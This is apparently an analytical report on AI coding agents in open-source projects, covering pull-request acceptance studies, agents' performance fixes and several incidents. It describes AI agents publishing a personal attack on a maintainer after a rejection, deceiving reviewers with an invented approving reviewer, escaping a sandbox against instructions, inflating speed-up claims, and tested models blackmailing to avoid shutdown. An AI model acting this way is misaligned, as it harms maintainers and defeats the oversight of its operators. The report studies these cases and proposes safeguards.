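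Most later studies use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Its main sample has 33,596 of them from projects with more than 100 stars, opened between late December 2024 and the end of July 2025. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, give the share of closed pull requests that projects merged:

| Author | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
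| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |
| People | 6,149 | 82.6% |

Together the five agents come to about 77%, but Codex opened two-thirds of their pull requests. Without Codex, the figure is about 58%.

The rates also depend on how a study treats pull requests that are still open. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) counts them as not accepted. That alone would lower Copilot's rate from 55% to about 43%, because roughly a fifth of its pull requests had no decision yet. The paper also found that documentation did well with most agents. Performance improvements, the type that Rathbun sent to matplotlib, had the lowest acceptance rate for four of the five agents. Projects accepted 68% of Codex's, 46% of Cursor's, 35% of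 Devin's and 27% of Copilot's. The fifth agent, Claude Code, submitted only three.

All these figures predate OpenClaw and cover only agents that leave recognisable traces. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, for example, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) searched for branch names such as "codex/" and for lines crediting Claude as a co-author. Studies would either miss an agent that used an ordinary account and left no such traces, or count it as a person.

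### Whose agents these are

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, while Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts. Russo (2026) reports in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in AIDev's main sample were merged within six minutes of opening. A maintainer is unlikely to have found, read and tested a stranger's code in that time.

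The more likely explanation is that developers were merging their own agents' work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Only someone with merge rights can do that. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reviews, where the author was the only human reviewer of 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of people's. It also reports that independent review of agents' code is growing, mostly because more of their pull requests are now reviewed at all.

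A recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 57.6% of the reviewed agent pull requests had reviews only from other AI agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found feedback or code edits from people in only 56 of the 364 merged agent pull requests it examined. Copilot and Devin, the agents with bot accounts, had opened 54 of those 56.

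Developers who merge their own agent's code have already decided that they want it, and they can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. An invented example shows how their success can hide a low acceptance rate for strangers. Suppose that a project's developers submit 90 agent-written pull requests and strangers' agents submit 10:

| Invented figures | Submitted | Merged | Acceptance rate |
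|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own developers | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Strangers | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Everyone | 100 | 82 | 82% |

This project would still accept 81% of all pull requests if it rejected every one from strangers. If strangers sent 100 pull requests and the project still merged one in ten of them, the overall rate would drop to 48%, even though neither group's rate had changed.

Few studies try to separate the groups, and none discussed here isolates strangers. The closest is a study by Cynthia and colleagues, which divided 1,701 developers who used agents into 390 core contributors, roughly the most active fifth in their projects, and 1,311 peripheral ones. But it included only developers who had opened pull requests before 2025 and whose agent-written pull requests all went to one project. Kai Gritun, with a new account and proposals in 95 repositories, would have been excluded on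 both counts. Some of the peripheral developers could also merge agents' work themselves, and were more likely than core developers to do so without running the automated checks.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports merge rates for agents' performance fixes, grouped by GitHub's label for each account's relationship to the project. Projects merged 77% of closed fixes from their owners' accounts, 51% of those from earlier contributors and 6% (3 of 48) of those from accounts with no association. The 6% can't be taken as the rate for strangers, because most of the 48 came from Copilot's and Devin's bot accounts, and a maintainer may have started the agent behind any of them. A first merge also changes an account's label to "contributor", and the researchers fetched the labels afterwards, so the group may be missing some fixes that were merged.

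Qi and colleagues also found that projects merged 37% of fixes from an agent they had never dealt with, but that figure includes fixes from owners trying a new tool on their own code. The closest figure to an outsider's merge rate is still Kai Gritun's 22%, which comes from a single agent.

Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests in 280 repositories and found that waiting times and rejections depend more on the project for agents than for people. In a project one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) slower than average, a typical wait of several hours becomes about 2.8 times as long for an agent and 2.2 times as long for a person. Most of the difference between agents and people remained after Russo allowed for the project role of the developer who launched the agent, as far as the data showed it. Written rules about agents could be part of the reason, but too few projects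 had them for Russo to test this.

### Agents and people in the same projects

Comparing agents with people in the same projects removes some of these problems. Qi and colleagues did so for five repositories, using pull requests opened between January and June 2025. Almost all of the agents' were from Devin:

| | Agents (1,059) | People (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
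| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if another account had approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if no other account had approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Much of the difference between 41% and 80% comes from people merging their own unapproved work, which Devin's bot account did not do. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone else, agents did about as well as people. But that comparison favors the agents, because developers who can merge their own changes have less need for someone else to do it. The agents' lower approval rate is harder to explain by self-merging.

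One pair of pull requests gives some support to Rathbun's complaint that maintainers judge the coder. In crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated results in a prompt. A collaborator's account posted an AI-written review two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The code was equally good both times, but no one had refused Devin's version, and a person who wants a change merged can ask a colleague to look at it.

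### Reasons for rejection

Most rejections come without an explanation. Watanabe and colleagues found none in 64.1% of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no clear reason for rejection in 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the people's. Maintainers aren't always responsible for the missing explanation, because some authors close their own pull requests the same day they open them.

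When a reason for rejection is available, bad code is seldom the main one. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 9.2% of the agents' rejected pull requests had been superseded by another solution, and 7.5% were closed for inactivity, mostly because Devin automatically closes its own after a week without a response. Another 2.9% were experiments never meant to be merged, including one whose author called it "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Only 1.1% introduced a bug or broke something, about the same as for people.

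Seven reasons for rejection occurred only among the agents' pull requests, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the sample had 545 rejected pull requests from agents and only 109 from people. About eight of the agents' pull requests were rejected for size. At the same rate, one or two of the human ones would be expected to fail for that reason, and finding none could easily be chance.

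Distrust of AI-written code was the reason in only one case, where the project's owner promised to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge." Shambaugh was therefore unusual in telling Rathbun that he objected to the contributor. Similar objections may have led to some of the unexplained closures, but the records don't show how many.

Another possible explanation is that agents know too little about the rest of a project, so reviewers repeatedly have to point them to existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for this in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. About 6.5% named something in the project outside the change under review. The study found no robust difference from comments on people's pull requests, though its method misses many such references. Farrag also notes that many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of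 developers who often work in the project, and these developers may have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

### Performance fixes, merged and rejected

Qi and colleagues studied the type of change that Rathbun proposed to matplotlib. They started with 71,677 agent pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars, up to 24 October 2025. They filtered these by text, classified them with language models, and checked the remaining candidates by hand, which left 1,262 fixes in 582 projects. Projects had merged 625 (57%) of the 1,105 that were closed. A merge took a median of 1.2 hours and a rejection about a day.

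Projects merged 73% of fixes from Codex, Claude Code and Google's Jules, 50% from Copilot, 42% from Cursor and 30% from Devin. Popular projects merged a smaller share. The third of projects with the most stars merged 44% of fixes, while the third with the fewest merged 64%.

A project's past treatment of agents predicted whether it would merge a fix better than anything the researchers measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Tests made no detectable difference, and neither did timings in the description once the researchers controlled for the agent. Fixes that replaced code instead of adding to it did better. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15% in a typical rejected one.

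Rathbun's change, which swapped one function for another in nine places, was of this favourable kind. Codex made a similar swap in protoactor-dotnet, a library for concurrent programs, replacing separate random-number generators with a shared one across 16 files. The agent's own operator merged the change eight minutes later.

Of the 480 rejections, 61% gave no reason. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), a mistake or slower code (8%), an unsuitable design (6%) and doubt about the benefit (6%). Matplotlib later judged the speed-up too dependent on the machine, a reason that would belong in the last group. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections. In one of these, from a project that modifies the game Skyrim, a reviewer asked Copilot what its change would save "in real world terms". Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described",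 and the pull request was closed within four hours of opening.

Maintainers sometimes have good reason not to ask for a benchmark. In dotnet/aspnetcore, Microsoft's web framework, Copilot submitted a change that stopped a function from creating two unnecessary temporary lists. The maintainer noted that there was no benchmark but found the change simple enough to judge by reading it, and the project merged it after almost a week.

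To see whether rejected fixes worked as claimed, Qi and colleagues drew 30 that reported a measurement and managed to run 23. An AI agent built the code before and after each change, ran the same task three times on both versions and compared the median times. A claim counted as reproduced if the measured gain was at least half the claimed one:

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

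A fix advertised as twice as fast therefore had to be at least 1.5 times as fast. Matplotlib's timings, which imply a speed-up of about 1.57, would have needed a measured result of at least 1.28. The 23 fixes did poorly:

| Result | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim reproduced | 6 |
| Faster, but by less than half the claimed gain | 4 |
| No measurable change | 5 |
| Slower | 6 |
| Crashed | 1 |
| Claimed change missing from the code | 1 |

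One agent's fix was supposed to remove duplicate file paths two to seven times faster, but with 1,000 paths it took two and a half times as long as the old code. Another fix, for a Blender add-on, was 57 times slower than the old code. The agent had taken both its "before" and "after" measurements from the same version. A change to the scheduling service Cal.com was 25% slower and lost half of the available time slots in one time zone.

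Most maintainers gave no reason and almost none asked for a measurement, so these results do not show that they had spotted the false claims. The sample is also small. For 16 of the 23 fixes, the AI agent had to devise the test task itself, and a fix that looks useless on an artificial task can still help with the one its author had in mind.

The researchers also tested 30 merged fixes, with 12 runs of each version at three sizes of task. Eighteen delivered a gain, three delivered a smaller gain than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower. A merge therefore doesn't guarantee a working improvement. In wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, the owner merged a Codex fix after four minutes with no comment. The fix was meant to store the result of a calculation for reuse, but it never did, so the program kept repeating the calculation. The two sets of results can't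 be compared to judge whether maintainers pick the better fixes, because the researchers chose the samples differently and applied different standards.

Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes also changed what the program did on inputs that their tests did not cover, and the descriptions did not mention it. In java-util, a Java library, a new search method ran 4.8 times faster on 600 entries but could fail to find an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. The tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases where they would run on it, so passing them did not show that the fix had done anything.

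## What the agents misjudged about how projects work

Matplotlib turned away the agent MJ Rathbun, and Wikipedia turned away the agent Tom, because of expectations about who a task was for and who had permission to do it. Neither project had to show that the work was bad, so the agents' replies that it was good did not address the reasons for the refusal. Open projects depend on many such expectations. Some are written down, and people learn the rest by watching how others behave before they join in.

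### Four norms and the reasons for them

Starter issues exist to recruit people, and an agent that completes one leaves no task for a newcomer to learn from. According to the June 2026 edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, the project offers them to newcomers "with a genuine interest in improving Matplotlib", in the hope that they will stay. The developers also hold a monthly meeting for new contributors and run a chat room where beginners can get comments on a pull request before submitting it. The Carpentries, which teaches workshops, describes starter issues in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* as opportunities for "guided and collaborative co-working".

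An agent's pull request can keep beginners away from a starter issue even if the code is never merged. Matplotlib does not assign issues. A contributor claims one by opening a pull request, and the project asks others to check for an existing pull request first and may close duplicates. While an agent's pull request is open, a beginner who follows these instructions will conclude that someone has taken the task. At matplotlib this lasted 40 minutes at most, because Shambaugh closed the pull request quickly. In a project where review takes weeks, an agent could keep newcomers away for that long with code the maintainers were never going to accept.

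Maintainers donate the time they spend on review. In January 2026, a few weeks before the matplotlib case, a maintainer explained in Scientific Python's *community considerations around ai* that projects will not merge a change until someone has read and understood it, because they have learned that rushing causes problems. Maintainers also have to fix any subtle bug that gets through.

Reviewers give their time expecting to talk to someone who understands the change. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* holds people responsible for the changes they submit, whatever tools they used, and says they should be able to explain those changes in their own words. The Scientific Python post warns that review can feel "hollow and dehumanized" if the contributor is inattentive. It also quotes Matthew Brett, who credits the success of NumPy and SciPy less to superior coding than to people working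 well together and enjoying it. If he is right, an agent that writes better code than most volunteers could still leave a project worse off by driving them away.

None of this is a general objection to agents. The Scientific Python post describes how its author was unimpressed by AI-written code until December 2025, when an agent solved a routine task much faster than before. It also raises the possibility of agents taking over maintenance chores, since the number of maintainers grows slowly and the chores keep them from more interesting work. The maintainers would choose those chores, whereas Rathbun chose one for them and left them to check the result.

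Projects expect contributors whose pull request is closed to ask about it in the thread or accept the decision. In its pull request template, Matplotlib invites contributors to speak up if a review is unclear or a suggested next step "seems overly demanding". A question in the thread reaches the people who made the decision, and later readers can see both sides. Asking also takes little effort, because a maintainer who changes their mind can reopen the pull request.

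Contributors may also criticise a decision in public, as long as they leave the reviewer's character out of it. Reviewers often have to refuse contributions, and if any refusal could bring a personal attack, some would start merging code to avoid trouble. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun summarised its article in four arguments. Three would have been acceptable in an opinion piece about matplotlib's policy: projects should judge code on merit, gatekeeping harms them, and a faster function is faster whoever wrote it. The fourth blamed the closure on the reviewer's "ego and insecurity".

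People follow this last norm partly because their own reputations are at stake. Shambaugh gives the example of the invented quotes in Ars Technica. The reporter publicly apologised and took responsibility, and readers knew whom to blame. He writes that an agent is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated", so a bad reputation does not deter it.

### The cases compared

The table sets the norm in each case against what the agent could have read and what it appears to have foreseen.

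| Case | Norm | Could the agent read it? | Did it foresee the effect? | Any sign of seeing the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun takes the starter issue | The task was for human newcomers | Apparently, in the discussion under the issue | No sign that it thought about newcomers | Only in the apology, which mentions "community goals" |
| MJ Rathbun publishes the article | Criticise the decision, not the person | Yes, matplotlib has a code of conduct | Yes, it wanted a permanent public record | None in that day's log; the apology admits it was "personal and unfair" |
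| Kai Gritun sends 103 pull requests | Let reviewers know who answers for the code | Often not, since many projects had no rule about agents | In part: it used past merges to seek more work | None known, and the harm is debatable |
| Tom edits Wikipedia | Get approval before running a bot | Yes | No sign that it expected a block | In part: it called the block "fair" and later criticised its own reasoning |
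| OpenAI's model opens pull request 287 | Post results only to Slack | Yes, in its instructions | Probably, since it meant to publish | Unknown, because OpenAI has not quoted its reasoning |
| AISI's agent defends its malicious code | Do not deceive reviewers | Not in AISI's prompt, though GitHub's terms ruled out what it did | Yes, it timed a comment to avoid suspicion | It concluded that it was probably on the real internet and carried on |

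The agents went wrong in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. Sometimes they did not know a rule, sometimes they knew it but gave it too little weight, and sometimes they correctly predicted the result of an act but did not treat that result as bad. Not knowing a rule explains most of Kai Gritun's case and part of Rathbun's first mistake, but little of the rest.

### Not knowing the rule

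Rathbun probably took the starter issue without knowing it was reserved for people. It had seen the "good first issue" label and read it as an invitation. Shambaugh's closing comment, which DeepakNess quotes, cited "the discussion in #31130" for the restriction. Rathbun said it had analysed that issue, but did not say whether it had read the discussion or only the description at the top.

If the November 2025 edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* was still in force in February, an agent could have read all of it without learning that this task was off limits. An early edition only asked people to "be wary" of posting a language model's output as comments. The November edition firmly banned such comments but did not reserve starter issues for people. The June 2026 edition warns that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on these issues.

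The agent would still have learned that it could not take part in a review, because a contributor has to answer questions and the November edition did not allow the agent to post its answers. The same edition described "taking some input, feeding it to an AI and posting the result" as worthless to the project, and Rathbun had done something close to that with Shambaugh's issue.

The agent promised in its apology to read project policies more carefully, but even the apology leaves some doubt about whether it had read matplotlib's AI policy. In the copy stored by Longterm Wiki, Rathbun wrote that matplotlib had reserved the issue for new human contributors "per their AI policy". The November edition of the policy contains no such reservation. The maintainers may have added one by February, or the agent may have wrongly attributed to the policy something it had learned from the closing comment.

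Asking a question under the issue first would have avoided the problem. The Scientific Python post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote around the start of 2026 that coding models make wrong assumptions and "just run along with them without checking", and do not ask for clarification. Under the November rules, however, even a question would have been an unwelcome AI-written comment, so an agent in this position has to ask its operator or pick another project.

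The software company Pydantic reports that GitHub has compared the flood of AI-written contributions to "Eternal September", the period from 1993 when the internet provider AOL brought a constant stream of newcomers to the Usenet discussion forums who did not know the customs there. Those who stayed could learn the customs and teach them to later arrivals. Rathbun's notes on what it learned are on its operator's machine, where other people's agents will not find them.

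### Knowing the rule and discounting it

After Shambaugh closed the pull request, Rathbun summarised the reason in its log as "Purely based on contributor identity", which is a fair account of the closing comment. The agent then treated that reason as illegitimate and looked for a hidden motive in Shambaugh's psychology. More reading would not have helped at this point, because the agent already knew the rule and was disputing it.

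Tom did something similar after it was blocked. It accepted that it should have applied for approval but complained that Wikipedia had no role for it. It later identified a "motivated reasoning failure mode" in its own conduct. That phrase describes discounting a rule well, but an agent can describe a fault well and still repeat it.

OpenAI's model is a less certain example. It was told to use Slack, which conflicted with the benchmark's rules. A person in that position would be expected to ask, or to put the employer's restriction first. The model may have considered both instructions and chosen the benchmark's, or it may have lost track of the one about Slack.

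Discounting a rule is sometimes justified, because some rules are bad and contributors improve projects by saying so. Matplotlib's maintainers were still debating their AI policy. The usual way to contest a rule is to follow it while asking the people who can change it to do so. Rathbun's log listed an appeal to the other maintainers as one of its next steps, but Rathbun had already published the article.

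### Foreseeing the result without treating it as bad

*Two Hours of War* is the best evidence of what Rathbun thought it had done, because the agent wrote it after publishing the article and before Shambaugh replied. One of its four lessons, "Research is weaponizable", is correct as a prediction, since the agent had just turned Shambaugh's record into a damaging story. But Rathbun listed this as a useful discovery, when people usually say it as a warning.

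Another lesson, that blog posts create "permanent documentation of bad behavior", was also right about the effect, because copies of the article outlasted its removal from the blog. The agent applied this lesson only to Shambaugh, although those copies also document its own behaviour. The other two lessons are that some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their merit, and that one should fight back. None of the four lessons is about what the article might do to the person it named.

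The agent could find fault with itself in other circumstances. A day earlier, after its replacements broke matplotlib's build, Rathbun had written that mechanical replacements are dangerous and that it should have tested its changes locally. Those lessons would make its next attempt safer. The difference may be that a failed build produces an error message and an unfair article does not.

The log can also be read as showing that the agent recognised the harm to Shambaugh and thought he deserved it. Words such as "scathing", "takedown" and "counterattack" suggest that it knew the article was hostile, and it called Shambaugh's decision discrimination. People who write call-out posts often think this way. On this reading, the agent's mistake was its judgement of Shambaugh, and better information about him might have corrected it. The log may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, so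 it is not enough to establish which reading is correct.

The apology slightly more strongly supports the view that the agent had overlooked the harm. It mentions the code of conduct, the reasons for limits on contributions and the right way to object, but no consequences for Shambaugh. He had spent hours that day drafting a reply so that the article would not be the only account of him online. He considers himself unusually well prepared for such an attack because he already understood agents and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. An apology that mentioned these consequences would have been better evidence that the agent understood them, though not proof.

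A later comment by the agent suggests the same thing. Shambaugh quotes the agent arguing that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event "bears less responsibility" than one who urges restraint beforehand, though most people would say the opposite. In the quoted passage, the agent discusses at length who is to blame for "the behavior" but never mentions the person it hurt. Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

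Rathbun understood that its article could damage a reputation but overestimated what the damage would achieve. The article did not get the agent's code merged, and it gave maintainers of other projects a reason to distrust the account.

AISI's agent spaced out its two comments so that nobody would connect them, which makes sense only if it understood that the comments were deceptive and that readers would object.

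### Why the agents behaved this way

The matplotlib article has four possible explanations, which could all be true. If the operator ordered the article, which Shambaugh thinks is less likely, the first three explain only why the agent complied so readily.

The persona file, which told the agent not to stand down, is the obvious explanation for how hard it pushed back. Karpathy's complaint that coding models are too agreeable and "don't push back when they should" lends this some support, because an agent that pushed back anyway had probably been encouraged to. The support is limited, since a model can be agreeable towards its user and combative towards everyone else on the user's behalf. The persona file also cannot explain the other cases, such as AISI's agent, which invented Lena Brandt without any instruction to deceive.

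Imitation explains more of the article's content. One reader of Shambaugh's blog, Jeff, argued that the agent has no feelings to hurt and responds the way it has seen others respond online. The excerpts Shambaugh published fit this. They include "Let that sink in", a guess at the opponent's secret insecurity and a closing "I know where I stand", all common in call-out posts. Imitation would also be a simpler explanation than a change of mind for how quickly the agent's tone changed. Within a day it wrote a denunciation, a work log and an apology, and each follows a familiar kind of blog post.

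Shambaugh considers it irrelevant whether agents are only playing characters, since a burglar is just as unwelcome if he is merely trying out the lifestyle. He is right about the harm, but the distinction matters for prevention. If the agent was completing a familiar story about prejudice, a closing comment that set up a different story, for example by directing the agent to other work, might have drawn a different reply. No one has tried this with Rathbun's set-up.

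Another explanation for the article is the agent's assigned goal. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, and the closure got in the way. One possibility Shambaugh describes is that the software met an obstacle to its goals and "chose to attack the human standing in its way". But the article was a poor way to get code merged. An agent intent on merges would have moved on to the next issue, as Kai Gritun seems to have done. Assigned goals explain the behavior of the professional operators' agents much better. Inventing a satisfied reviewer was a sensible way to get malicious code accepted, and leaving the sandbox was the only way for OpenAI's model to open its pull request.

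According to the operator, nobody read the article before Rathbun published it. That lack of review explains why the article became public, but not why the agent wrote it. People also write angry replies, but many reread the draft the next morning and delete it. Rathbun published about half an hour after it would first have seemed useful to link its work to the blog.

The matplotlib article most plausibly came from a combination of a combative persona, a familiar genre and a standing instruction to blog, with nobody checking what the agent wrote. The behavior of the agents run by OpenAI and AISI can be explained by their pursuit of a task alone.

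### Evidence from experiments

Shambaugh's comparison with blackmail is based on tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. By his summary, the models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal affairs, leaking confidential information and taking lethal actions. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A reader of Shambaugh's blog called the tests "advertisements disguised as research" and said the company had prompted the models to misbehave, removed their guard rails and given them everything they needed.

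The objection that such tests are contrived is a good reason not to use them to estimate how often agents will threaten people, but a weaker reason to doubt that a model can do so at all. The other objection, that the models were prompted to misbehave, would be more damaging if true, because a model following instructions reveals little about what one would do on its own. The matplotlib case was not contrived, since nobody designed it and the agent faced nothing worse than a closed pull request. But nobody outside knows what the operator had told the agent, so it may have been prompted to misbehave.

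The replays of the AISI incident avoid much of this trouble because they began from real events that had affected real people. An early warning about harm to real people prevented most of the attacks, so Mythos 5 could give weight to harm when alerted to it in time. Once an attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real rarely stopped it.

In that second result, the model had the information and continued, so ignorance cannot explain its behaviour. In AISI's follow-up simulations, too, it could identify the harm when asked directly but often did not act accordingly. It is unknown whether the same was true of Rathbun.

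The OpenClaw agent Ash emailed invented accusations about a named person to its whole mailing list without first checking whether they were true.

### Safeguards inside the agent

Three safeguards would address these failures directly. The agent could need approval before it publishes anything, it could stop when someone refuses its request, and it could avoid writing about named people. They would have made different amounts of difference:

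| Case | Approval before publishing | Stopping after a refusal | No writing about named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Would have stopped the article if the operator had read it and objected | Would have stopped the article | Would have stopped the article in its published form |
| Kai Gritun | Would have slowed it down | Little effect | No effect |
| Tom | Might have kept the operator's name private; the edits would probably have gone ahead | Would have prevented the complaint and the posts about the block, but not the edits | Would have kept the operator's name private |
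| OpenAI's model | Would have stopped the pull request if the model could not get around the check | No effect, since nobody had refused yet | No effect |
| AISI's agent | Would have stopped the malicious code, on the same condition | Could have prevented the false reviewer, but not the malicious code | No effect on the false reviewer, who did not exist |

Approval covers the most cases, but its value depends on how a developer builds it. Rathbun's rules were all text that the model could reinterpret. Nenad N, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, saw this as the main flaw, because the whole safety layer was in the persona file with "nothing underneath it". Another reader, Curtis, called such a layer "a suggestion box". He described a separate program that holds every important action until the user approves it, which would have kept the article in a queue as a draft. Both readers were promoting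 their own agent software, but the argument is sound. OpenAI's model got out of a sandbox, so even a separate program helps only if the agent cannot switch it off or get around it.

A coding agent loses less from safety of this kind than Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, suggests. She objects that it defeats the purpose, and Shambaugh quotes her view that an OpenClaw agent without its claws is ChatGPT "with extra steps". But a coding agent can still read, test and write code all night without approval, and a person can look over the finished pull requests in the morning. Kai Gritun's pull requests, about seven a day, would have been few enough to read.

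The more serious weakness of operator approval is that it depends on the operator's care and knowledge. Someone who tells an agent to stop asking questions will probably approve drafts without opening them. Jacobs thought Tom was doing useful work and might have approved its articles in good faith, even though Tom lacked Wikipedia's permission. Approval helps when the operator knows the project's norms or is willing to look them up.

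Software could make an agent stop after a refusal without anyone's attention. Rathbun's log includes the single command it used to get the state of its pull request and the comments on it from GitHub. A program between the agent and GitHub could run the same check, allow one question after a closure, and then block further comments in that project. It would also have to hold back blog posts that link to the closed pull request, because Rathbun published its attack on its own site. The rule would have covered OpenAI's model too if it counted technical barriers as refusals.

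For AISI's agent, the rule would have to apply from the first serious objection, rather than from when the maintainer closes the pull request. The drawback is that reviewers often object to good code and expect the contributor to answer. A workable compromise might be to let an agent reply to technical questions but hand over to a person as soon as someone accuses it of wrongdoing.

A complete ban on writing about named people would be too broad for open-source work. An agent has to address reviewers by their account names, and it should credit the person who reported a bug. Rathbun should have given Shambaugh more credit for his measurements. The ban would also be easy to get around, because an article about "the maintainer who closed my pull request" identifies him to anyone who follows the link. A narrower rule against describing a person's motives or character would have removed the worst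 of Rathbun's article and left its argument about policy intact. Lena Brandt calls for a separate rule that an agent may never pose as someone else.

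## What an operator risks

An operator who runs an agent without such safeguards can lose accounts, attract public anger and be sued over text they never read. MJ Rathbun's operator has avoided the worst of this by staying anonymous, but that protection may last only until someone goes to court.

### Consequences so far

The operator wrote in their statement that "the mob" would expect them to have done more about the article. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." One reader of Shambaugh's blog mocked "the classic 'social experiment' defense", and another was tired of people who use strangers this way and then blame the mob for objecting. Readers could not complain to the operator's employer or friends because they did not know the operator's name.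 Critics of the Wikipedia agent Tom did know its operator's name, because the agent had published it.

Operators can also lose their accounts. GitHub suspended the fake accounts that AISI's agents had used, and Wikipedia blocked Tom. Rathbun's account is a less clear example, because the operator may have stopped using it when Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down. An operator who loses an account may also lose their best record of what the agent did, because under its Terms of Service GitHub normally deletes a closed account's profile and repositories within 90 days.

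An agent that writes in public every day leaves clues about whoever runs it. Shambaugh found a few that narrowed the operator's location and demographic, and kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. Other people were already looking, and one reader traced the agent's profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans at the Smithsonian Institution and died in 1943. Another wondered whether someone was running a group of agents named after crustacean researchers. None of this identified the operator, and such guesses could easily have led to the wrong person.

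Strangers may also try to take control of the agent, as some reportedly did by planting prompt injections in Rathbun's repositories. Kim Bruning, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, warned against letting an "unhardened bot" go near them. An agent that reads such text may have access to its operator's accounts and perhaps their money. Hostile instructions can also be given openly. Another reader proposed that projects charge agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each pull request, hoping operators would decide agents were too risky to run. An agent whose persona file tells it to be resourceful might find a way to pay.

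### Who answers for an automated account

GitHub allows automated accounts but requires a person to set up and answer for each one. The terms in force since 27 April 2026, about two months after the matplotlib case, prohibit bots from registering themselves. A person may create a "machine account" solely for automated tasks, but must accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner remains "ultimately responsible".

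Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account. Rathbun's idea of reopening a blocked pull request "from a different account" would break this rule if it meant opening a second free machine account.

GitHub also holds users responsible for their content "and any harm resulting from it", and for everything that happens under their account. GitHub makes no exception for an agent that does something its owner didn't expect or follows an instruction a stranger planted. If someone sued GitHub over an agent's post, the company could require the account holder to cover its legal costs.

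These terms are a contract with GitHub and offer little to a maintainer. Users agree to release GitHub from any claims over their disputes with each other, so Shambaugh could not expect compensation from the company. An email address is enough to open a free account. The terms also don't require a machine account to carry a label or show its owner's name, so Kai Gritun's profile could omit that it belonged to an agent without breaking these terms.

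### Tracing an operator

A maintainer who wants a name will probably have to start a lawsuit. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, in a copy from May 2025, limit the release of private account data to cases where the user consents or someone serves a valid legal demand. In a civil case, a subpoena (a formal demand for records) can obtain:

- the names and email addresses on the account
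- billing information
- the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, from which someone registered the account
- the IP address in use at a relevant moment, such as when the agent posted the link to its article

Full access logs require a search warrant or a court order linked to a criminal investigation, and private repositories always require a warrant. Someone suing for defamation might therefore learn which connection the account used on 11 February, but could not get GitHub to hand over earlier versions of SOUL.md from a private repository. GitHub asks for at least two weeks to look into a request, and normally sends the user a copy first so they can challenge it.

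The Intercept (2023) pointed out that there are public ways to find the email address behind a GitHub account, and that a litigant can then use it to subpoena more data about the user. An internet provider may be able to match an IP address to a subscriber. Few people seem to go this far. According to GitHub's *2019 Transparency Report* (2020), civil litigants made only about 3% of the requests for user information that year.

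Rathbun's set-up made its operator harder to trace. When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, one company typically has the customer's account details, the instructions and the resulting text. OpenClaw has no register of users, and Rathbun's operator used models from several companies. A published article does not show which model wrote it, so a claimant would not know which company to ask, and each company would have only part of the record.

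The operator might still have been traced through the agent's GitHub account or the model service OpenRouter, which may have had payment details. The virtual machine protected the operator's files but would not by itself have hidden their internet connection. The agent was "untraceable", as Shambaugh calls it, for a volunteer without a subpoena, but a court might have got further. Even a court might find nothing if an operator gave GitHub false details, masked the connection and ran an open model at home.

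### The matplotlib article under US defamation law

Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, but no court is known to have considered it. Defamation law in the United States is mostly state law and varies in its details. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, sets out the tests in Delaware and Tennessee. Broadly, the person suing has to show a false and damaging statement of fact about them, publication to someone else, fault and harm.

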